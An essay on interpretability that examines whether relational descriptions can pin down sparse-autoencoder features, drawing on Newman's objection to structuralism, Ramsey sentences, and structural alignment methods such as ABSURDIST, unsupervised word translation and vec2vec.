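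A direct test would start with features that several readers had failed to label from examples. One group of predictors would get only the examples, and another would also get a chain of relations that ends in tokens. Both groups would predict which new texts activate the feature and what changes when someone inhibits it. If the second group did better, the relations would have supplied information that the examples did not. That result would not show whether the predictors understood the feature, a limit that applies to any description that ends in tokens.

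## The objection that structure alone says almost nothing

Relational descriptions of features rely on the names of the tokens and the relation "raises by", both of which an interpreter knows independently. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, showed that a description that uses neither kind of knowledge carries almost no information. His paper was about physics, but the argument applies to anything described only by its structure.

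### The argument against Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that people know the qualities of their own experiences but only the structure of the world outside them. Newman compared this knowledge of structure to what a blind man could learn about a picture from someone's description.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

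If we know only the structure of the world, we know that its objects form some pattern W under some relation, and nothing else about that relation. Newman objected that this is true of any collection of the right size:

1. Take any collection with as many members as W has positions.
2. Assign each member to a position.
3. Call two members related if W joins their positions.
4. In Russell's logic any set of pairs counts as a relation, so this relation exists.
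5. Under this relation, the collection has the structure W.

The claim that the world has structure W therefore conveys only how many objects there are. But we clearly need evidence to answer some questions about structure, such as whether matter consists of atoms. Newman took this to mean that matter falls into groups that we can study one at a time before we study how they fit together. In this sense, the stations of the London Underground are its atoms. We can't determine whether matter also consists of atoms just by counting objects.

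Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He admitted that his statements had been "either false or trivial" and explained that he had always assumed more than structure. He thought that experiences and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that people can perceive this relation. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, he never explained how people could know that it also holds where nobody perceives it.

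### The invented network with fewer names

The invented network's eight links show how much each kind of name contributes. If X, Y and Z are the only variables, these links uniquely identify each feature.

Now replace the four token names with variables as well, and add that the seven things are all different. (Without this addition, one token could fill both input blanks.) Leaving that clause unwritten, the description becomes:

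$$
\begin{aligned}
\exists p, q, x, y, z, r, s\;\big(\;& p \xrightarrow{2} x \;\wedge\; q \xrightarrow{2} y \;\wedge\; x \xrightarrow{1} z \;\wedge\; y \xrightarrow{1} z \\
\wedge\;& x \xrightarrow{1.5} r \;\wedge\; y \xrightarrow{1.5} s \;\wedge\; z \xrightarrow{0.5} r \;\wedge\; z \xrightarrow{0.5} s\;\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

There are two ways to fill these blanks:

| p | q | x | y | z | r | s |
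|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#" | "grass" | X | Y | Z | "00FF00" | "green" |
| "grass" | "#" | Y | X | Z | "green" | "00FF00" |

Z is in the same place both times, so the description still singles it out, at least under the laxer rule that ignores ambiguity elsewhere in the theory. But X and Y trade places, so an interpreter couldn't tell from this description alone whether X promotes the hex code or the English word.

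More claims about links would not help, because the exchange preserves every link and every absence of a link. Any claim about links that is true before the exchange is therefore true after it. Such a relabeling is called a network symmetry.

The last step is to replace the relations "raises by 2", "raises by 1" and so on with variables. The description now claims only that there are seven different things and four relations that form this pattern. Seven coins, numbered 1 to 7, satisfy it if we define the relations as follows:

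| Relation | Holds from … to … |
|---|---|
| In place of "raises by 2" | 1 to 3, 2 to 4 |
| In place of "raises by 1" | 3 to 5, 4 to 5 |
| In place of "raises by 1.5" | 3 to 6, 4 to 7 |
| In place of "raises by 0.5" | 5 to 6, 5 to 7 |

Coins 1 and 2 stand in for the input tokens, coins 3, 4 and 5 for the features, and coins 6 and 7 for the output tokens. All eight claims are true of the coins, even though the coins don't raise anything. We can define relations that make the claims true for each of the 5,040 ways to assign the coins, or any other seven objects, to the blanks.

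### Keeping the names of observable things

Ramsey's method replaces only the theoretical terms with variables, but Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived Newman's objection in 1985, argued that keeping the observational terms doesn't help much. If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of mathematics, provided there are the right number of objects.

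Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved a more exact version. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model (a set of objects and relations that makes it true) whose observable part matches the observable part of the world and whose unobservable part has as many members as there are unobservable things. This slightly corrects Demopoulos and Friedman, because a theory can have only true observable consequences and still lack such a model. The difference probably matters only if there are infinitely many observable things, so it can be ignored for a finite vocabulary.

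Suppose the tokens in the invented network keep their names and the interpreter records the observed scores. The token "#" raises "00FF00" by 4 and "green" by 1, and "grass" raises "00FF00" by 1 and "green" by 4. The features and every relation that involves them become variables. Imagine a device that looks up these four scores in a table. It has no features, but its case has three screws. As with the coins, we can define relations between the tokens and the screws that follow the pattern of the eight links. Adding up the paths through the screws then gives the observed scores, so the Ramsey sentence is true of the device.

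Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, criticizes the philosopher John Worrall for overstating this result as the claim that a Ramsey sentence only sets a minimum number of objects. The sentence also implies the observable facts, so a device with different scores would not satisfy it. The problem is that it adds almost nothing to those facts. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence is therefore very close to constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about observable things. The counterpart in interpretability would be someone who accepts a diagram of features as a way to predict outputs but has no view about what happens inside the network.

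### Restricting which relations count

Another reply is that the relations among the coins are only lists of pairs, not real relations. Newman anticipated this. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and showed that excluding such relations doesn't help. If we print a diagram of the network and put one coin on each node, "lies on a node that raises the other coin's node by 2" is a real relation between coins, since it depends on where they lie. It produces the same pattern as the list.

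Requiring the relation to be important as well as real doesn't answer the objection, because we can't judge a relation's importance when we know only which things it joins. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world.

Carnap did something close to this in the *Aufbau*, also published in 1928. He tried to define every scientific concept by structure alone, and noticed that shuffling the basic elements always produces other relations with the same structure. He therefore required relations to be "founded", meaning roughly that they are natural and that people can experience them. He proposed to count foundedness as a basic concept of logic, but Demopoulos and Friedman deny that a definition containing it is purely logical.

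The best-known version of this reply is in Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Putnam had argued, much like Newman, that any consistent theory with true observable consequences comes out true if we choose suitable referents for its non-observational terms. Lewis answered that some referents are better candidates than others. According to *Lewis on magnetism*, his theory is that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making the sentences that speakers accept true and giving their words objectively natural referents. This commits Lewis to a view about the world, which van Fraassen, in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, describes as the position that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary.

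For features, a standard of naturalness would have to favor some directions in a layer's activations over others. Sparsity is the usual reason for preferring one set of directions, but dictionaries trained from different starting points contain different features, so sparsity alone doesn't determine which ones are natural.

### Requiring a causal relation

Newman's own solution was to allow that we know more than the structure of one relation, which he called causal proximity. Roughly, two events are causally proximate if they overlap or happen near each other. The claim that unperceived events have structure W under this relation is no longer trivial, because whether the relation holds between two events is a matter of fact.

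He admitted that this solution has drawbacks. We learn what proximity is from our own experiences and have to extend the concept to events inside atoms, which nobody experiences. And if we can know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world, it is unclear why we can't know others.

These drawbacks are smaller for a neural network. An interpreter can compute or measure the number that "raises by 2" stands for even when the things it joins have no names, so nobody has to extend the concept to cases that are impossible to examine. The invented network's description should therefore be read with only X, Y and Z as variables. Newman's objection doesn't make the description trivial, because the coins and the screws don't raise anything and so fail to satisfy it.

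The interpreter still has to say which causal relation the description uses. For example, X has a virtual weight of 1.5 to V, but switching X off has no effect on V, so the same features form one pattern under virtual weights and another under measured effects. An interpreter who said only that the features are "connected" would leave the relation unspecified and would move back toward treating it as a variable.

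### Symmetries and near matches

Even when we know what the relation is, a description may fit more than one feature, as the exchange of X and Y shows. In the invented network at least Z is unique, but in some structures nothing is. Newman mentions a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Each person knows exactly two others, who don't know each other, so no description in terms of acquaintance alone picks out any one of them, even though we know what acquaintance is.

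Naming some parts of a structure can remove its symmetries. In the invented network, naming "#" is enough to identify everything else. X is the thing that "#" raises by 2, Y is the other thing that raises Z by 1, and the remaining tokens follow. In the ring of acquaintances, naming A identifies C as the person A doesn't know, but B and D can still trade places until one of them is also named. So the number of anchors a description needs depends on the structure, and one anchor may identify some features and not others.

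Exact weights can also remove symmetries. If Y raised "green" by 1.4 instead of 1.5, X and Y would differ even without token names. Trained weights have many decimal places, so two different features are unlikely to have exactly matching links throughout a large network.

But interpreters don't write descriptions that precisely. If they round the weights or accept an error of 0.1, X and Y become interchangeable again. Lewis's rule for near-realizations doesn't help when two candidates are almost equally close.

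Near matches also become more common as dictionaries grow. Suppose a description consists of eight claims, each of which is true of one feature in ten, independently of the others. In a dictionary of a million features, the expected number of features that satisfy all eight by chance is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1^8 = 0.01$$

The number rises to about 0.7 if the interpreter lets one claim fail, and to about 23 if two can fail. It would probably be higher for real features, because a feature's siblings share many of its neighbors and would tend to satisfy the same claims. Leaving neighbors unnamed weakens the description further, because "excites a feature that promotes 'green'" is true of more features than "excites Z".

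Landau and Keren report a similar problem in comparisons between whole models. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible chance correlations grows with the size of the models. When they corrected for this, many reported similarities between models disappeared, but some more local ones remained. An interpreter can check a single feature in the same way by counting how many other features in the dictionary fit its description almost as well.

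### Which unit, and what it represents

If a description passes this check and fits only one feature, we know which unit it refers to, but not what that unit represents. Landau and Keren treat these as separate tasks. For example, "the feature that '#' raises by 2" identifies X, but "#" begins hex color codes, headings and hashtags, so the description doesn't determine whether X represents one of these, all of them or just the character.

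Fodor pointed out a general form of this difficulty, which he called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light sometimes triggers the same state as a dog, a theory of representation has to explain why the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, instead of representing "dog, or horse in poor light". Listing everything that triggers the state can't explain this, because the list includes the mistakes.

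Some researchers have looked for the answer in structure itself, reasoning that internal states represent things in the world if the states are arranged as those things are. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses several such matches. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the activations language models produce for color words are arranged somewhat like the colors themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' activations that follow the order of historical events and the locations of places.

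Williams argues, citing Newman, that such matches are too common to determine what a state represents. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the patterns wouldn't represent asteroids. A match could also be a side effect of another match. The way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how the colors are related, so a model that matched the statistics of the text would match the colors too.

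His condition is that the system has to exploit the match. First, later processing has to respond to the relation between the internal states. If neurons differ slightly in color, their shades might line up with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the system's success at its task has to depend on how good the match is. Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Each is active mainly in one location, and cells for neighboring locations excite each other strongly. Several models of how rats plan routes use these connections to find the shortest path, so a more accurate match would produce better routes.

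A language model that works only with text never deals with cities or colors directly, so what counts as success is less obvious. To decide, Williams follows Nicholas Shea and looks at which outcomes shaped the system's behavior. Next-token training rewards probable text, true or not, but further training on human ratings can reward answers because they are true or helpful. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting text but fail at stating facts.

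A model trained only to predict text could still represent real places as a step toward its predictions, or it could rely on word statistics alone. Williams proposes testing this by shifting the model's internal arrangement toward the real relation and, separately, toward the statistics of the text, to see which shift improves its performance more. The test needs cases where the two differ, for instance if people mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital.

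The evidence so far is partial. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that adding a particular vector made a model turn "Poland" into "Warsaw". The same vector often moved other countries toward their capitals, but in 37% of cases it had no effect. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the country. But they didn't run the same test with text statistics, and they scored answers on whether they were true, although their models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that text-only models could in principle represent real things, but that whether they do is still an open question.

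A feature's links are evidence for the first part of this condition, but they don't show what counts as success. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Suppose a disk error similarly wrote a perfect copy of the invented network into an empty file. Any description that identifies X in the trained network would also identify its counterpart in the copy, because the links are the same. But Shea holds that Swampman's states have no settled content until he has interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. On that view, X could represent something in the trained network while its counterpart represented nothing.

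## Matching concepts across systems by structure alone

A description that names its relation avoids Newman's objection but can still fit several things. To test how well relations identify items in practice, researchers take two systems that contain the same items and hide the labels. They then try to pair up the items using only the similarities between items within each system.

### Four items and two tables

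Suppose two people each rate how different a dog, a wolf, a shark and a piano are from one another. The first person's ratings come with names:

| | Dog | Wolf | Shark | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Shark | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Piano | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The second person's ratings have numbers in place of names:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
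| 1 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the names with the numbers. For each one, we compare the six distances in the first table with the corresponding distances in the second and add up the differences. The two best pairings both match the shark with item 1 and the piano with item 3:

| Distance | First person | If dog is 2 and wolf is 4 | If dog is 4 and wolf is 2 |
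|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to wolf | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog to shark | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Wolf to shark | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dog to piano | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Wolf to piano | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Shark to piano | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total difference | | 3 | 7 |

Every other pairing totals at least 11, so the best guess is that item 2 is the dog. But suppose the second person thought that dogs were more like sharks than wolves are, and gave item 1 a distance of 5 from item 2 and 7 from item 4. Both pairings would then total 5, so we couldn't use the tables to tell the dog from the wolf.

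Trying every possible matching works only for small systems. There are about 3.6 million ways to match ten items one-to-one with ten others and about 1.3 trillion ways to match fifteen with fifteen, so researchers need a faster search.

### Translating between two people's concepts

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, built a simple neural network for this search, called ABSURDIST. It has one unit for every possible pair, such as "dog" and item 2, and the unit's activity *C* stands for the strength of that pairing. All units start near 0.5. If both systems have *n* items, the support for pairing item *q* with item *x* is

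$$R(q,x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r \neq q}\;\sum_{y \neq x} e^{-|D(q,r)\,-\,D(x,y)|}\; C(r,y)$$

where *D* is the distance between two items in the same system. In the example, the wolf is 2 from the dog and item 4 is 3 from item 2. With four items, *n* − 1 is 3, so this adds $e^{-1}/3 \approx 0.12$ times the strength of the wolf's pairing with item 4 to the support for pairing the dog with item 2. Each pairing also loses strength when either of its items has other strong pairings. After 4,000 rounds, the program accepts any pairing with an activity above 0.55.

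To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random on a plane and made a second system by copying the points and shifting each one slightly. The table shows how often the program paired every item correctly:

| Items | Size of the shifts | All pairs correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | under 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 92% | under one in a trillion |
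| 3 | 0.6% | 23% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 17% | under one in a trillion |

When the shifts were tiny, larger systems were easier to match, because each added item gives every other item one more distance to identify it by. But doubling the shifts cut the success rate for 15 items from 92% to 17%, and two people's concepts presumably differ by more than half a percent.

The program can also distinguish items that have the same set of distances to the others. In one five-item system, two items each had distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400. The program could tell them apart because it matches all the items at once and the other three had distinctive positions. Lewis's definitions similarly identify all the new terms at once.

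Goldstone and Rogosky then gave the program one correct pairing as a hint, by starting that pairing's unit at a higher activity. Without the hint, the program paired 31% of the items correctly in 15-item systems with shifts of 0.6%. If the hint had corrected only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1) / 15, or 35.6%. Accuracy rose well beyond that, so this one outside link also helped the program pair other items correctly. The extra gain was generally larger in larger systems.

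Goldstone and Rogosky present their program, ABSURDIST, as a reply to Fodor, who argued that judging how similar two people's concepts are requires finding some beliefs that they literally share. ABSURDIST needs no shared beliefs because it compares the distances between concepts in one person's system with the distances between concepts in the other's. One person's concept of an alligator may resemble another's concept of a crocodile, but it corresponds to the other's concept of an alligator because that concept plays a more similar role. Goldstone and Rogosky add that the program doesn't identify what either concept refers to in the world.

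### Words, pictures and sounds

The artificial systems were near copies of each other. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested systems from different sources: a large body of web text, about 9 million labeled images and about 2 million labeled sound clips. For each source, they gave every concept a vector based on which other concepts tend to appear with it.

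They scored a pairing by the correlation between the two systems' similarity tables, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared networks, except that here the pairing itself was in question. They sampled up to 10,000 pairings at each level of accuracy and checked whether more accurate pairings scored higher. For text and images, the rank correlation between accuracy and score depended on the number of concepts:

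| Concepts | Correlation between accuracy and score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Matching by structure is therefore much better at identifying a concept's group than at distinguishing the concept from similar ones, such as a dog from a wolf.

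The correct pairing doesn't always score highest. Roads and Love measure this with an "alignment strength", which is 1 if no wrong pairing beats the correct one and 0 if they all do. For 10 concepts, it was 0.50 with text and images and 0.61 when they added sounds. For 59 concepts, it was about 0.95 with or without sounds, which suggests that roughly one in twenty of the wrong pairings they sampled still beat the correct one.

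Roads and Love showed that the information needed to match concepts is present, but they did not search for the correct pairing. They included only concepts that appear in all the systems. Most of their image and sound data came from labels that people or machines had assigned, so human categories had already shaped it. However, they also got relatively high alignment strength with vectors computed from image pixels.

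### Translating words without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did search for the pairing, among 200,000 words per language. They started with a vector for each word, computed separately for each language from its own Wikipedia, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Look for a rotation that moves one language's vectors onto the other's. A second network tries to tell the rotated vectors from the real ones, and training adjusts the rotation until it can't.
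2. Among the most frequent words, take pairs that are each other's nearest neighbors as a provisional dictionary, and compute the rotation that fits these pairs best.
3. Translate each word as its nearest neighbor in the other language, after a correction for "hubs", which are words that lie close to a great many others.

A rotation doesn't change the distances between words within a language, so the method can succeed only if the two languages already have similar patterns of distances.

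The table compares the method with a rotation fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 known words, using the same hub correction. The numbers are the percentage of 1,500 test words for which the first choice was a correct translation:

| Language | From English: dictionary | From English: no dictionary | Into English: dictionary | Into English: no dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
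| French | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 25.6 |

For Spanish, French and German, structure alone did as well as the dictionary. Conneau and colleagues say that their method also works very well for distant languages, but it trailed the dictionary by 5 to 10 points for Russian and Chinese. The dictionary's scores were low for these languages too. No rotation fits them well, so part of the problem is that the patterns of distances differ, which a better search wouldn't fix. Conneau and colleagues attribute Esperanto's low scores instead to their test dictionary, which ignores words with several meanings.

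The text used to train the vectors matters as much as the language. When Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a different collection of web text, accuracy at translating words from English to Italian without a dictionary fell from 66.2% to 45.1%. They attribute most of this gap to the text, and suggest that Wikipedia articles in different languages use words in similar combinations. Even vectors for a single language can be hard to match, which is the subject of *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018).

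Other researchers replaced the contest between networks in the first step. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, criticize the contest as sensitive to its settings. They instead match the overall shape of the two sets of vectors and then refine the match repeatedly, which works if the sets are similar enough. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a method closer to the four-item example, which builds a first dictionary by comparing each language's table of similarities between all its words.

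### Translating between embedding models

A text-embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to translate vectors from one such model into those of another. For each pair of models, they used a million vectors from each, with no passage shared between the two sets. As in word translation, a second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones. Training also requires that translating a vector there and back should recover it, and that translation should preserve the similarities between vectors. When the researchers dropped either requirement, accuracy fell to zero for the pair of models they tested.

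In the main test, the system translated the vectors of 65,536 passages from the same source as the training data, in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest real vector in its batch belonged to the same passage. There were two baselines. One used the original vectors without translating them. The other, optimal transport, looked for the best overall pairing between the two models' vectors for the same batch of passages, which is an easier task because every vector is sure to have a partner. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the twenty combinations:

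| Models | vec2vec | No translation | Optimal transport | vec2vec on tweets | vec2vec on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| GTE to GTR | 91 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 12 |
| GTR to E5 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 1 |
| Stella to GTE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Stella and GTE were both built on the language model BERT, and their vectors were so alike that they needed no translation, so the other three rows are the real test. Optimal transport failed there. Its best-scoring version, which compares distances within each system as the four-item method does, ranked the correct passage between about 2,700th and 3,900th on average, when chance would be about 4,096th. The vectors evidently contained enough structure to identify the passages, since vec2vec succeeded, but comparing the distances directly did not recover that structure.

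vec2vec also has limits. It did much worse on medical records, which have a vocabulary of their own. Translating into CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, was correct at most 35% of the time, and never for GTE. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, accuracy fell to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. Training was also unreliable. In fifteen attempts with unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the published results are the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations.

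Matching an unknown system to a known one can also give names to the unknown system's items. Jha and colleagues translated vectors of emails into the vector space of another model, where existing tools could turn them back into text. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructed emails leaked some information about the original. This standard was loose, since any information counted, and the test used only 50 emails.

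### Features of different language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE features between language models, but used the features' activity to pair them rather than structure alone. They ran both models on the same text and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most closely across tokens. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or other non-words, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs.

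After pairing the features, they tested whether the paired features have similar relations within each dictionary. One measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of decoder vectors to its main directions and calculates how well the two sets of directions correlate. The other, like Laakso and Cottrell's method, compares distances between decoder vectors. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for a baseline of randomly shuffled pairs. The distance measure was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for the baseline.

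They also ran SVCCA on groups of features that respond to words on one theme:

| Models | Theme | Features | Paired | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All but the last result were statistically significant. Features that fire on the same tokens therefore tend to have similar neighbors by direction, at least in the middle layers, where the scores were highest. But the distance measure of 0.195 is low in absolute terms, and the structural methods rely on distances. Lan and colleagues did not test whether the decoder vectors alone are enough to recover the pairs.

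### What carries over to features

Goldstone and Rogosky's result about hints is encouraging for matching features, because two models with the same tokenizer have the same tokens. Each token is a known pairing, so an interpreter who matches features by their links would start with thousands of correct hints. The interpreter could also use relations other than similarity. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended ABSURDIST to relations that have a direction and a strength, as virtual weights do. However, interference weights would add noise, since they can differ between networks that do the same job.

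The other results carry over less well to features, because most of the words and passages tested had a counterpart in the other system. Every passage in Jha and colleagues' tests had a vector in both models. Features often lack a counterpart, since even dictionaries trained on the same layer from different starting points can share only a minority of their features. Adding features therefore doesn't necessarily make matching easier, because a feature's distance to a neighbor that exists in only one dictionary has no counterpart in the other.

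Splitting causes a related problem. If one dictionary has a single base64 feature and the other has three, no one-to-one pairing is right. Lan and colleagues dropped such cases, although a group of features might legitimately match one. Dictionary size could also be a problem, since the Gemma dictionaries in their study had only 16,384 features each, which would be too few if matching features took as much data as vec2vec needed.

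Some methods also return a partner even when none exists. Translating a word as its nearest neighbor always produces a translation, and a feature found in only one network would likewise get a wrong partner. Requiring two features to be each other's nearest neighbors removes some of these errors. ABSURDIST can leave an item unpaired. Goldstone and Rogosky showed this with two four-item systems in which three items matched and the fourth had no counterpart, as when one person has a concept of truffles and the other has a concept of morels. This was a single small example, and the odd item was clearly out of place.

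If an unnamed feature matches a labeled one, an interpreter can test whether that label also fits the unnamed feature. Even if neither has a label, the match is evidence that the features are not just artifacts of one dictionary. Crosscoders and universal SAEs, which learn a single dictionary of features shared by several models, could provide similar evidence without a separate matching step. These methods can't help with a feature that exists in only one network, so an interpreter has to describe it by its links within that network.
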